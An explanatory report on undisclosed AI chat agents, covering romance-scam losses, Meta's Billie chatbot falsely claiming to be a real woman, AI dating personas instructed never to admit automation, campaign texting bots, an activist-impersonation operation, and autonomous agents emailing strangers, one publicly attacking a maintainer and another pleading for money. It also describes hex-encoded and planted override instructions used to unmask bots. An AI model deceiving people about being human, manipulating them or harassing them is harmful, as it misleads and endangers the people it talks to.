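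Some scammers in West Africa seem more interested in faking faces and voices than in text. Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* (October 2026) describes channels that discussed face-swapping and voice-cloning software, and some channel leaders offered classes and packages of AI tools. The study covered only channels that openly associated themselves with the "Yahoo Boys", a loose network of online fraudsters, so it gives a partial picture.

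The developers' reports are also incomplete, because a company can describe only the customers it catches, which leaves out anyone running a model on their own computers. One way around this is to talk to scammers directly. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that attracts scammers and uses a language model to play the victim in long conversations, so that researchers can study their tactics on a large scale.

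Potential victims can use the same chatbots. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. If Martin pasted in the messages about Elena's uncle, he would probably get a useful warning. Her good-morning messages from the first two weeks would contain much less evidence of a scam.

### How much of the money involves AI

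Americans report very large losses to the types of fraud that include romance-baiting, but only a small part of that money has a known link to AI. The FBI reports the two amounts separately for 2025.

| Type of complaint | All reported losses | Losses in complaints linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
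| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Romance-baiting has no row of its own. Since it ends in a fake investment, much of it probably falls in the first row, along with frauds that involve no friendship or romance. The closest category is cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion, but that also includes people who joined a fake investment group after seeing an advertisement.

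The AI column covers any complaint that reports AI-related information, including fake celebrity videos and cloned voices, so it doesn't measure fraud by chat agents either. The $19 million for romance fraud appears to include about $5 million from calls in which a scammer imitated a relative in distress.

The column also misses many cases, because victims can report only what they noticed. The FBI takes the gap between the two investment figures as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. If other compounds work like those of the 34 insiders, a language model helped to write or translate the messages in a large share of these frauds. They still wouldn't be frauds by an AI agent, because a person chose the target, read the replies and sent the messages.

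Reported losses to investment and romance fraud total $9.6 billion, and complaints that mention AI account for $651 million of that, so the reported losses with some link to AI lie between those two figures. Losses from scams in which software held the conversation could be well below $651 million. Unreported losses would raise all of these totals, and AARP believes that reported losses are only a fraction of the true cost. Worldwide, criminals have laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to these scams over about four years, according to research that Gressel and colleagues cite.

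People aged 60 and over, like Martin, reported $584 million of the romance losses, or 63%, and $3.5 billion of the investment losses. They also reported $352 million of the AI-linked losses, in 3,143 complaints. Those complaints averaged about $112,000, nearly three times the average for all complaints from their age group. AI may not explain the higher average, because investment fraud makes up most of the AI-linked losses and tends to cost victims far more than other internet crime.

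## Who else uses undisclosed chat agents, and who has been harmed?

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. The chatbot belonged to Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and was not part of an attempt to rob him. Dating apps, sellers of adult content, political campaigns and covert influence operations also use software to chat with people, and they vary widely in how much they hide.

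### A character on Messenger

Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the case for Reuters from interviews with the family and the complete chat, which was only about a thousand words long. Billie began as one of 28 AI characters that Meta launched in 2023, many of them tied to celebrities. The original had the face of the model Kendall Jenner and played an older sister who gives advice. Meta deleted the group within a year but kept a version of Billie with a different picture. It isn't clear how Wongbandue found it. His first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot soon began flirting.

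He called the chatbot, Billie, his sister and invited her to visit, but never asked for romance. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When the chatbot wrote that its feelings were more than sisterly, he suggested they meet first and see. It offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could visit instead, and repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot assured him that she was, and gave him a New York address with an apartment number and a door code.

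Meta had put a warning at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, and beside the name was a blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. In the conversation, the chatbot denied being an AI, and Wongbandue believed it. He was badly placed to weigh that denial against the label. A stroke in 2017 had ended his working life, he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening that was still months away.

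The transcript is strong evidence of why he set out that evening, but much weaker evidence of why he fell. He was hurrying to a train in the dark with a roller bag, and a man in his condition might have fallen on any such trip. The death certificate lists neck injuries as the cause of death.

It is harder to judge whether an honest answer would have kept him at home. His daughter thinks it probably would have, and her view is supported by the fact that he asked for the address only after the chatbot had told him it was real. On the other hand, he went even though his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of it, his wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. But none of them could tell him that Billie was a chatbot. His wife thought a human scammer was luring him to the city, and the family found out about Billie only when they looked through his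 phone the next day.

Meta's internal chatbot rules, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. They also permitted romantic conversation with children. After Reuters asked about that provision, Meta removed it and called the examples erroneous, but left the rules on romantic roleplay with adults unchanged. The company declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or explain why its bots could say they were human. Four months after he died, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan, and other Meta characters also suggested meetings and said they were real. The death is a single case, but the replies that led up to it were typical of the product.

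Current and former Meta employees told Reuters that the company's chatbot rules reflected its emphasis on getting people to use the bots more. According to two people familiar with the meetings, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded managers because safety restrictions made the bots boring. A chatbot built to hold people's attention, with no rule against lying about what it is, can invite a confused man to New York, as Billie did, without anyone at Meta intending it.

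Meta's best-known later change came in January 2026, when it began blocking teenagers worldwide from its AI characters until it had a version for their age group. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) adds that the block also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software identifies as teenagers, and that the announcement came a week before a trial in Los Angeles over harm to children. Adults kept their access (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*), so the change would not have protected Wongbandue.

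Billie falsely claimed to be human, and other chatbots on Meta's services have also made false claims about themselves. 404 Media's *Senators letter demand Meta answer for AI chatbots posing as licensed therapists* covers a complaint from US senators about characters that Instagram users had built with Meta's tools. Some of these characters told people seeking mental health help that they were licensed therapists, and the senators' staff got many of the same results in their own tests.

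### Characters that write first

Wongbandue sent the first message by accident, but Meta has also tested characters that message people unprompted. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes the project, which the contractor Alignerr calls "Omni", for bots that users create in Meta's AI Studio. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces a sample message in which a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offers recommendations for the next film night. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature.

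A bot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation that the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages in that time. It could send one follow-up and had to stay silent if the user ignored it. According to training materials described by The Decoder, the aim was to get people to use the chatbots more.

These limits rule out Elena's first text to Martin, because a bot could never write to a stranger. They offer less protection to someone already attached to a character. Wongbandue sent more than five messages, so he would have qualified for a follow-up if he sent them within two weeks. Sending five messages is a sensible sign of interest, but a lonely or confused person can also send that many.

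Alison Lee, who used to work in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Reuters that chatbots seem more human when they appear among people's private messages, because users have learned to treat that part of the app as personal. Wongbandue's family found his chat with Billie at the top of his inbox, just above those with relatives and friends in Thailand.

### Chats that customers pay for

On OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content, customers pay partly for contact with the person in the pictures. Some management agencies have software write the messages instead. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots impersonate OnlyFans creators* names NEO Agency, which managed about 70 creators and used a chatbot called FlirtFlow for half of them, although the site's terms prohibit this. Unlike Elena, the creator is a real person and the customer knows what she looks like, but she isn't the one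 writing to him.

Products differ in how much of the chatting they automate. According to The Post Millennial's *OnlyFans models use AI chatbots to talk to unwitting viewers*, which relies partly on reporting by Vice, ChatPersona drafts replies that a person must send. Supercreator can detect when a subscriber comes online and start the conversation itself, and the creator steps in when there is money to be made. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but Supercreator's approach resembles the "Date Bait" scam, in which a chatbot handled the early conversation and people took over later.

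Impostors exploit the same expectation. Malwarebytes' *Scammers target OnlyFans users with deepfakes* (2026) warns of fake creators who steer fans into private messages and ask for money. One video animated a still photograph of the creator Elaina St. James and added a clone of her voice. The case is evidence of faked video and sound, but it doesn't show whether software or a person wrote the messages that followed.

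The evidence of automated writing is better for a group of accounts on X that flirt with strangers and then promote OnlyFans pages. Malwarebytes' *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (September 2026) describes tests by the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado. The accounts sent him similar opening messages, claimed to live in his city, and asked about his location, interests and job. Any script could do that, but when Majado sent one account an instruction encoded in hexadecimal, which writes text as pairs of digits and letters, the account followed it and answered "Pineapple". When he asked for a reply of exactly 12 characters, an account wrote "Imnotabotfr", which has 11, and then appeared to notice the mistake. Others sent voice notes that read out a number or username he had just given them.

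Malwarebytes treats this evidence as suggestive, not conclusive. People miscount letters too, and a voice note made to order could come from a person or from speech software. The "Pineapple" reply is fairly good evidence that a language model wrote that message, since a simple script would be unlikely to contain a decoder and a human flirt would have little reason to obey a row of digits. A person could still have been involved, because a worker who pasted each incoming message into a chatbot and sent back the answer would produce the same result, and workers in scam compounds do roughly that. Majado's tests covered several accounts, too few to show how common the practice is.

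The encoded instruction reveals a machine when the machine obeys it, much like the nonsense and override messages that did well in the Turing tests. Malwarebytes concludes that unusual requests no longer separate people from machines, but that is true only of requests that a machine could not once have handled.

### Dating apps full of invented people

The most fully automated courtship on record took place on a network of more than 20 dating apps that Anthropic banned from its services in 2026. A Chinese studio advertised the apps as entirely human. In two weeks of April, more than 4,700 personas running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote to at least 25,000 people, apparently in the United States. They sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person, or nearly seven a day.

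The studio told the model never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. About one profile in four belonged to a real person. The studio paid these people for video calls, for following users on social media and for each message, and a second AI model drafted three replies for them to choose from. They were there mainly to make the apps seem genuine. A user who had a video call with one real match might well have assumed that the others were real too.

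Users had a limited allowance of messages and bought coins to continue, so the studio could earn money by keeping them writing. That didn't require a persona to do anything difficult, which explains how the studio could automate so much more than the scam compounds did. A romance-baiting syndicate earns nothing until a skilled worker talks the victim into a transfer.

Claude went along with nearly all of it. Anthropic found that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and that no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The model's reasoning sometimes identified the harm in continuing, but its replies stayed in character.

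### Texts from a campaign

Political campaigns are more open about their purpose, since a text that praises a candidate is clearly meant to win votes, but they may hide who is writing. The fullest account of a single race is Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A group called Defend Our Courts hired the company Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal judge Chris Taylor, who won easily. The message introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant" and invited questions about Taylor's record. That is good disclosure by the standards of this field, though a hurried reader might not take the phrase to mean AI.

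Other campaigns may disclose less. NPR's July 2026 article *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes companies that train bots to sound like the candidate. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text and that the AI takes over when someone answers. A voter who correctly judges that a person wrote the first message could therefore be wrong about every later one. Josh Justice, whose conventional texting company competes with these companies, thinks campaigns should say at once that a persuasive bot is writing, but he added that such a disclaimer "defeats the purpose".

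The bots also record what voters care about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. Someone who asks about police reform presumably knows that the campaign wants their vote, but may not realise that their question is also useful to the campaign.

Unlike the persuasion experiments, these campaigns show how often people answer an uninvited text. In Wisconsin, just over 10,000 people replied, or about 0.9%. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another seller of AI texting, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which means 0.5–2% of recipients have conversations that long. Vector had sent 2.5 million texts. If each went to a different person, those rates imply 12,500 to 50,000 long conversations, a range that includes Santalucia's count of 20,000 to 30,000.

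If a long conversation moved opinion by 10 percentage points, the average shift across everyone Vector texted would be between 0.05 and 0.2 points. In Wisconsin, the average shift would be 0.09 points even if everyone who replied had a full conversation, and some may have replied only to make the texts stop. Shifts this small could matter in a very close race but in few others. All of the figures come from people with a commercial interest, and the gap in reply rates shouldn't be attributed to the Wisconsin bot's candour, because the two companies contacted different voters and may count replies differently.

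It is hard to say how many campaigns do this. Convos worked with ten campaigns in its first year, and by July it had reached about half of its 2026 target of more than 100. Co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that the models learn only from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, and that voters can text questions to the number until the campaign ends. Santalucia said that clients prefer not to go public, partly because they don't know how voters would react.

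### Borrowing a real person's friends

In its misuse report, Anthropic describes removing accounts it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and its political front. The operators copied a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn how he wrote, and told the model that it was now him. Claude then discussed politics with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that they were talking to an AI.

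An impersonator starts with trust that someone else has built up over years, so they have much less trouble getting a reply than Dana, the invented campaign volunteer, who has to earn a stranger's attention. The operators sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 of the contacts at once. They also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Elsewhere in the operation, they sorted targets by details including arrest history.

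Two-way chat seems to be the exception among influence operations. Most of the operations in Anthropic's report used AI to produce articles, social media posts or broadcast scripts, and most of that material drew little or no response from real people. Anthropic sees what its customers ask the model to write and much less of what happens afterwards, so it can't tell whether the false activist changed anyone's mind.

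### What harm is known, and to whom

The harms fall into four kinds. The evidence that each occurs is usually better than the evidence that AI made it worse.

| Harm | Documented | Inferred | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Savings lost to romance-baiting; paid messages on apps full of AI personas | That people lose more to software than they would to human writers | Older people with savings; people looking for company |
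| Physical danger | One death on the way to meet a chatbot | Arrest of people in Iran who confided in a false friend | People with impaired judgement; dissidents |
| Grief and shame on discovery | Fraud victims whom the FBI referred for suicide intervention | Extra pain from learning that the partner was a machine | People who confide illness or distress |
| Loss of trust in real contacts | Public warnings by creators; complaints from voters | That people withdraw from friends or from genuine strangers | People whose contacts an operator impersonates |

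Financial losses are the hardest harm to attribute to undisclosed chat agents. A romance-baiting victim would have lost savings to a human writer too. The dating apps are a clearer case, because without the software there would have been few matches to pay for, but Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent. An OnlyFans subscriber who enjoys a chat with FlirtFlow gets messages for his money, but not the attention of the particular person he paid for. Whether he lost all of his money or only part of it depends on what he thought he was buying.

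The documented evidence of physical danger is a single death. A mother in Florida also sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, alleging that one of its characters caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company says it tells users prominently that its characters aren't real people. If so, the suit concerns alleged harm to someone who had been told the character wasn't real, which is a different danger from Billie's. The risk to the activist's contacts is inferred but plausible. People who thought they were talking politics with a friend were giving their opinions to an organisation that kept files on them, in a country where some of the people on file had already been arrested.

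There is little direct evidence of how much people grieve when they discover that their companion was a chatbot. Wongbandue never found out that Billie was one. The dating studio's records of suspicious users show that some people came close to finding out, but not how they felt. The best evidence comes from fraud victims, but they lose a companion and their savings together, so their distress can't be attributed to either loss alone. Learning that the companion was a machine rather than a person might be worse for some people, because nobody was ever there, and a relief to others, because no person had been laughing at them.

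So far, the main signs of lost trust are precautions and irritation. Some OnlyFans creators now pay services to take down fakes of them, and others post warnings to their fans. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even with a personalised answer she would have "no idea who's on the other side". The activist's contacts may have lost more than Party has, because once they learn of the impersonation, they have to work out which messages he wrote himself, and they may hesitate before answering the next one.

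Older people report the largest romance losses to the FBI, but age alone is a poor guide to who is at risk. Wongbandue's wife and children noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop him, but he had damaged judgement, few people to see outside his family and a habit of messaging friends late at night. An operator doesn't have to know any of this in advance, because people like him may be more likely to keep replying. The 99% of voters who never answer are a disappointment to a campaign, but a business that charges by the message can ignore people who don't reply and earn most from those who write every day. Some of the people writing on the dating apps were seriously ill or in distress.

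## What happens when AI agents contact strangers on their own initiative?

An AI agent with a broad goal and an email account may write to people whom nobody told it to contact. In the best-known cases, from December 2025 to September 2026, the agents mostly said that they were AI, and most recipients lost only some time. But one agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had blocked it. Elena's operator chose to target people like Martin, whereas in these cases, as far as anyone can tell, no person picked the recipients. This makes it harder to say who should be held responsible for the messages.

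### From a goal to a stranger's inbox

An agent that starts conversations needs software to prompt it repeatedly, like Elena's timer. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes how OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, does this. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. The agent can edit this checklist, so it can add a step such as "find this person's address" in one session and carry it out in the next.

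An agent given a vague goal has to decide what counts as progress. If the goal is to be kind and the agent has only a browser and an email account, it can look up someone whose work is public and email them to say thank you. Once it sends the message, the task looks finished, but the agent gets no sign of whether the recipient wanted the email unless they reply.

Agents don't contact strangers just because they have the tools to do so. In a two-week trial in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used the scheduling features unless an owner directed them to, and kept asking for instructions even when told to act autonomously. One agent, told to check email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when to stop. Some of the agents that did write to strangers had been told to choose their own activities, and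 others were running out of budget. These are the cases that made the news, so they are poor evidence of how often agents contact strangers.

### Thank-you notes from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which a group called AI Digest gives leading models computers and open-ended goals. In December 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. The agents had a Google email account, but nobody told them to use it, according to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the project's own summary, which says the agents took the goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". The agents also sent these emails to educators.

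On Christmas Day one of the emails reached Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Claude Opus 4.5 had found his address through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a contribution there reveals its author's email. Willison's *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) shows that the sender line named the model, so the email didn't mislead Pike about what had written it, but he was still furious. In his public reply he objected to the resources that AI consumes and to being thanked by a machine for his work on simpler software, and a clearer label would not have addressed either objection.

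The agents had carefully checked that each email was sent correctly, but not whether anyone wanted it. Under a procedure they named "Law M", they confirmed that the "Message sent" notice had appeared, that the Sent folder had grown by one, and that the time and recipient were right. Emailexpert considers this a way of simulating a human sender, but that seems a stretch, since checking a Sent folder deceives nobody. After complaints from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and the developer Dan Abramov, the agents began designing an opt-in scheme. The project's staff then changed the prompt to stop unsolicited emails. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience", Gizmodo reported.

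### A letter to a philosopher

In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, received an email with the subject "A note from an unusual reader". It discussed his recent paper on AI and consciousness, and disclosed in the second paragraph that the writer was an agent running on Claude Sonnet. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* traces the email to Alexander Yue, a Stanford student who built the agent in 306 lines of code. Yue gave it memory, web access and limited credit, and told it to decide "what it wants to do" and "who it will become". The agent read philosophy papers and wrote to Shevlin and two researchers at AI companies.

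Shevlin was interested rather than annoyed, and replied. The agent couldn't read his answer, perhaps because of an error, so he lost only the effort of writing it. But for most of a month he didn't know who had set the agent up, because the email named the model but not the person responsible.

Yue and Shevlin warn against treating the letter as evidence that the agent was conscious. Shevlin points out that models discuss consciousness because people do, and models learn from people's writing. Yue's instructions also encouraged the topic, since an agent that has to decide who it will become, on a dwindling budget, is likely to write about its own existence and then search for people who study the subject.

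That would explain why a few academics get so many of these emails. More agents wrote to Shevlin after he posted about the first. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, summarising New York Times reporting, adds that an agent calling itself Isabella Cognita offered to help the researcher Cameron Berg with his work on AI consciousness. Another asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to pay to keep it running.

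### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh maintains code for an open-source Python project that did not accept AI-generated contributions. In early 2026 an agent submitted some anyway. When Shambaugh blocked it, the agent published a blog post that named him and called him a prejudiced gatekeeper, according to the blog AI Weirdness. The dispute was about AI-written code, so it had little to do with an AI passing as human, but the person who ran the agent was unknown.

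Shambaugh was harmed more than the other recipients because the post was public and appeared in searches for his name. He thought a human reader would be confused but could ask him about it. He was more worried that hiring software might find the post and report that he was a bigot.

Six days and many angry posts later, someone claiming to be the operator came forward and denied having told the agent to attack anyone. The instructions this person supplied were not obviously hostile. AI Weirdness conjectures that models trained on so much fiction tend to escalate a conflict as a story would. The account doesn't establish that the person was the operator or that the instructions were complete. If the denial is true, fairly ordinary instructions can produce a personal attack; if not, a person used an agent to harass someone and then blamed the software. In both cases, the operator let the posts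 continue for days.

### Two emails to a security expert

On 2 September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails whose senders claimed to be autonomous agents. The first came from "Tenner", which described itself as a Claude instance with a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its operator had set three rules: not to borrow the operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Tenner set up its own mail server and sent Schneier a list of the barriers it had met, asking for nothing in return.

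The second email presented a survey of Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. Of the 477 forum servers that responded, 257 required an application to join, and eight of those had planted instructions to catch bots. On the largest of the eight, the instructions were for any bot to ignore everything else and answer 24 + 24. Another had an instruction, written in invisible characters, to list "safety" among the applicant's interests. The agent wrote that it had not applied to any of the servers.

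Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, and they took up little more than his reading time. It is unclear whether an agent chose to write to him. A commenter suspected that people were passing off their own odd behaviour as the work of autonomous models. Schneier replied "Possibly", adding that both emails read like AI. The style suggests that a model wrote the words, but a person could have told it whom to write to. Each email also linked to a website with the agent's findings, so an operator might have wanted the publicity. If so, a human was posing as an autonomous AI, the reverse of Elena's disguise.

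### The job-seekers of iLands

The largest known source of such messages is iLands, an app on which people create agents that socialise, make things and look for paid work. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote in a post shared by the freelance writer Ernie Smith (2026) that agents pay their own running costs in tokens, at roughly 1,000 to the dollar. They start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, so the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", which Tang describes as recoverable.

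Many agents have looked for income by emailing strangers. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith recounts getting more than a dozen offers in three days, typically to do research for about $25. As a freelancer who makes his living from such work, he found them insulting. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, counted about 40 emails from agents in a week (Koebler, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026). Most asked for donations or paid work.

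These agents usually disclosed that they were AI and wanted money, but some still used pressure. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one called Yun, which wrote that its token budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic" and whose profile picture appeared to show a child. Figures from Tang, the founder, make the plea misleading. Of more than 27,000 agents, 173 were in Deep Rest, and all of those could return. A reader who paid $20 to save Yun would be acting out of pity over a danger that the founder's account contradicts. That comes close to manipulation, even though Yun disclosed its identity and purpose.

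Recipients can also miss a disclosure. On 11 September an agent called Valdris emailed Rascal News, a site about tabletop games, to advertise a five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure. In the email, Valdris identified itself as an iLands agent. Five days later a staff member replied to explain the site's policy against AI work, not realising that no human would read the reply (Codega, 2026, *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*). Codega thinks the agent's creator, a user called Maltrix, probably told it to make and market something. Judging by its log, the agent seems to have looked up the recipients itself.

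The agents use social networks as well as email. By 23 October iLands had 77,508 active agents, and 5,210 had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X, according to iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*. On Mastodon, a social network of separately run servers, a moderator who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026) described sign-up spam on other servers and linked it to Smith's article. The moderator's own server was not affected because new members must ask to join.

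Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That may be true of each email, but iLands has an interest in such contact. Its home page advertises a "First Paycheck" programme for outside income and presents two letters to philosophers as success stories. In one, an agent called Pip, unconnected with Yue's, asked Shevlin for work and got a paid commission. Ord shared the other, and iLands calls its sender the first agent in its records with verified dollar earnings.

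### Do sites reward bots for hiding?

Tenner complained in its email to Schneier that websites refused it just as they refuse bots that don't disclose they are AI, even though it declared itself an AI in the first line of every post. It said captchas, checks on its internet address and minimum account ages had stopped it before anyone asked who it was. It wrote that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment."

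Tenner's account isn't entirely consistent. Tenner said one of its three rules was to declare itself an AI, but the rule it listed only forbade claiming to be human when someone sincerely asked. Still, the main observation is plausible, because a captcha can't take such a declaration into account.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though. If a site turns away declared and undeclared bots alike, a bot gains nothing by either hiding or being open. Hiding helps only where openness makes refusal more likely. Valdris, for instance, read that the games site EN World doesn't accept AI-generated work, and did not write to it. An agent with looser ethical instructions could have sent the adventure under a human name and perhaps got it published. Similarly, a bot might get into a Lemmy forum that rejects AI applicants if it avoided the trap and wrote a convincing application. The incentive to conceal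 therefore comes mainly from rules against AI that are hard to enforce.

Sites still have good reasons to refuse declared bots. Declaring a bot is easy, so spammers would do it too if it got them past the captcha. A site also can't tell from a declaration what the bot is for or how many more will come. Sebo's 40 emails would have taken just as long to deal with however well each was labelled. A forum may also exist for people to talk to other people, in which case even a declared bot is unwelcome.

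A label is more useful when it identifies someone the site can hold responsible. OpenSea's *Agent accounts* explains that any account on its marketplace for digital collectibles can carry a flag showing that software runs it, and that a separate link identifies the owner once both accounts have confirmed it. One of Schneier's commenters proposed letting agents pay a tiny fee instead of solving a captcha, which would at least make mass sign-ups cost something. By contrast, the software firm Nylas offers mailboxes for agents that its *Agent Accounts* describes as "indistinguishable from a human-operated account".

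### Who answers for the message

The operator is arguably the most responsible, because they give the agent its goal and its mailbox and decide whether anyone reads the messages before they go out. AI Village's staff, for example, could have banned unsolicited email in their December instructions, as they later did. Operators are responsible even if they never told the agent to send a particular message, because they can now foresee that an agent with a vague goal may write to strangers, and they can require it to ask permission first.

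Each of the agents that wrote to Sebo may have had a different creator, and each creator may have thought one polite email harmless. Only iLands, which hosts the agents, could have noticed that dozens were writing to the same man. It also set up the token system that gives them a reason to ask for money, although Tang says the prices only reflect the cost of computing. After the complaints, iLands added an unsubscribe link and said it was reviewing limits on how often agents write and how many can write to one person. A host can set such limits in advance, as Meta did when it had its own characters stop after one unanswered follow-up.

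The model's developer is less directly responsible for the message, because the same model writes invited and uninvited emails, and its instructions often don't show whether the recipient has agreed to be contacted. The developer bears more responsibility if harmless instructions lead to harmful behaviour, as may have happened in Shambaugh's case, because the fault then lies partly in the model's training. AI Weirdness blames people who let agents run without supervision, but also suggests that companies might do better not to offer such tools. Shapira and colleagues leave open how to divide responsibility between the agent's owner and the company that supplies the model.

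A more immediate problem for recipients is finding anyone to complain to. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes a well-researched sales email from an iLands agent called Christopher. The agent disclosed that it was an AI and told him that "no is a complete answer", but he couldn't tell whether a person had approved contacting him or who would take responsibility for what followed. He proposes that such messages carry a verifiable statement of whose authority the agent is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it. The email Pike received came from an agentvillage.org address, so he could at least see which project had sent it. Shambaugh waited six days for someone to say the agent was theirs, and then had only that person's word for it.

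## Is it wrong to hide that a speaker is a machine?

Hiding that a speaker is a machine usually wrongs the person it is talking to, even if that person loses nothing by it. The wrong can be small, and a good enough reason can outweigh it. Dana, the campaign volunteer who is really a language model, is a better test of this claim than Elena, whose operator is after Martin's savings. Suppose Dana texts Martin before a local vote on closing Harris Street to cars. The messages openly ask him to vote yes, and every argument in them is true and relevant. Martin, whose only mistake is thinking that Dana is a person, looks up two of the claims, votes yes and never regrets it.

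### Does Dana manipulate him?

If manipulation is hidden influence, whether the campaign manipulated Martin depends on what moved him. He could see the arguments and knew what Dana wanted. But perhaps he read to the end only because he thought a neighbour had given up an evening to write to him. If so, that belief influenced him too, and he couldn't easily discover that the campaign had planted it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that hidden influence is manipulation only if it also exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. Courtesy to neighbours isn't obviously a weakness, so by this stricter test the campaign probably didn't manipulate him.

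Dana is harder to defend under accounts that treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and the campaign wants Martin to believe something false about Dana. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Dana's traffic figures are good reasons, but a volunteer's text also carries an unspoken reason, that somebody in town cares enough about the street to spend an evening on it. Software can send the same text without anyone caring that much, so if that reason influenced Martin, he relied on a bad one.

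The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits Dana's case worst. The strict version covers only influence that skips deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, so it doesn't apply here because Martin deliberated. A looser version covers any non-rational influence, but it would also make dressing up for a job interview manipulative. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, but Dana's messages seem to have helped Martin respond to his reasons.

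*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but these criteria don't settle the matter either. Dana probably meets the test for intent, because the model plans how its messages will serve the campaign's aim, but fails the test for harm, because Martin is no worse off. Whether Dana meets the test for incentives depends on whether the developer trained the model with rewards for influencing people. On covertness, the paper lists several things a person might not know, including that a system is operating at all, but leaves open which of them matter. It does show that a message can be manipulative even if everything in it is true, as when someone tells you about real plane crashes to keep you off a flight.

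Sophie Gibert offers a way past the disagreement by arguing that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, showing that Dana was manipulative wouldn't settle whether the campaign had wronged Martin. Martin ended up no worse off, but that is a weak defense of the campaign. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may be justified overall, but most people would still think it better to find an honest way to help her. If they are right, manipulation can count against an act even when the target benefits.

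### Who Martin thinks is listening

The right most plausibly at stake is Martin's right to decide whom he talks to and on what terms. People decide how much to reveal and how hard to try based on who they think is listening. Martin might tell a volunteer that he used Harris Street to reach the hospital when his wife was dying, but not want a campaign's software to store that. He might spend forty minutes on a careful reply, hoping to change Dana's mind. Even if he does neither and loses nothing, the campaign has still decided for him whom he talks to and on what terms.

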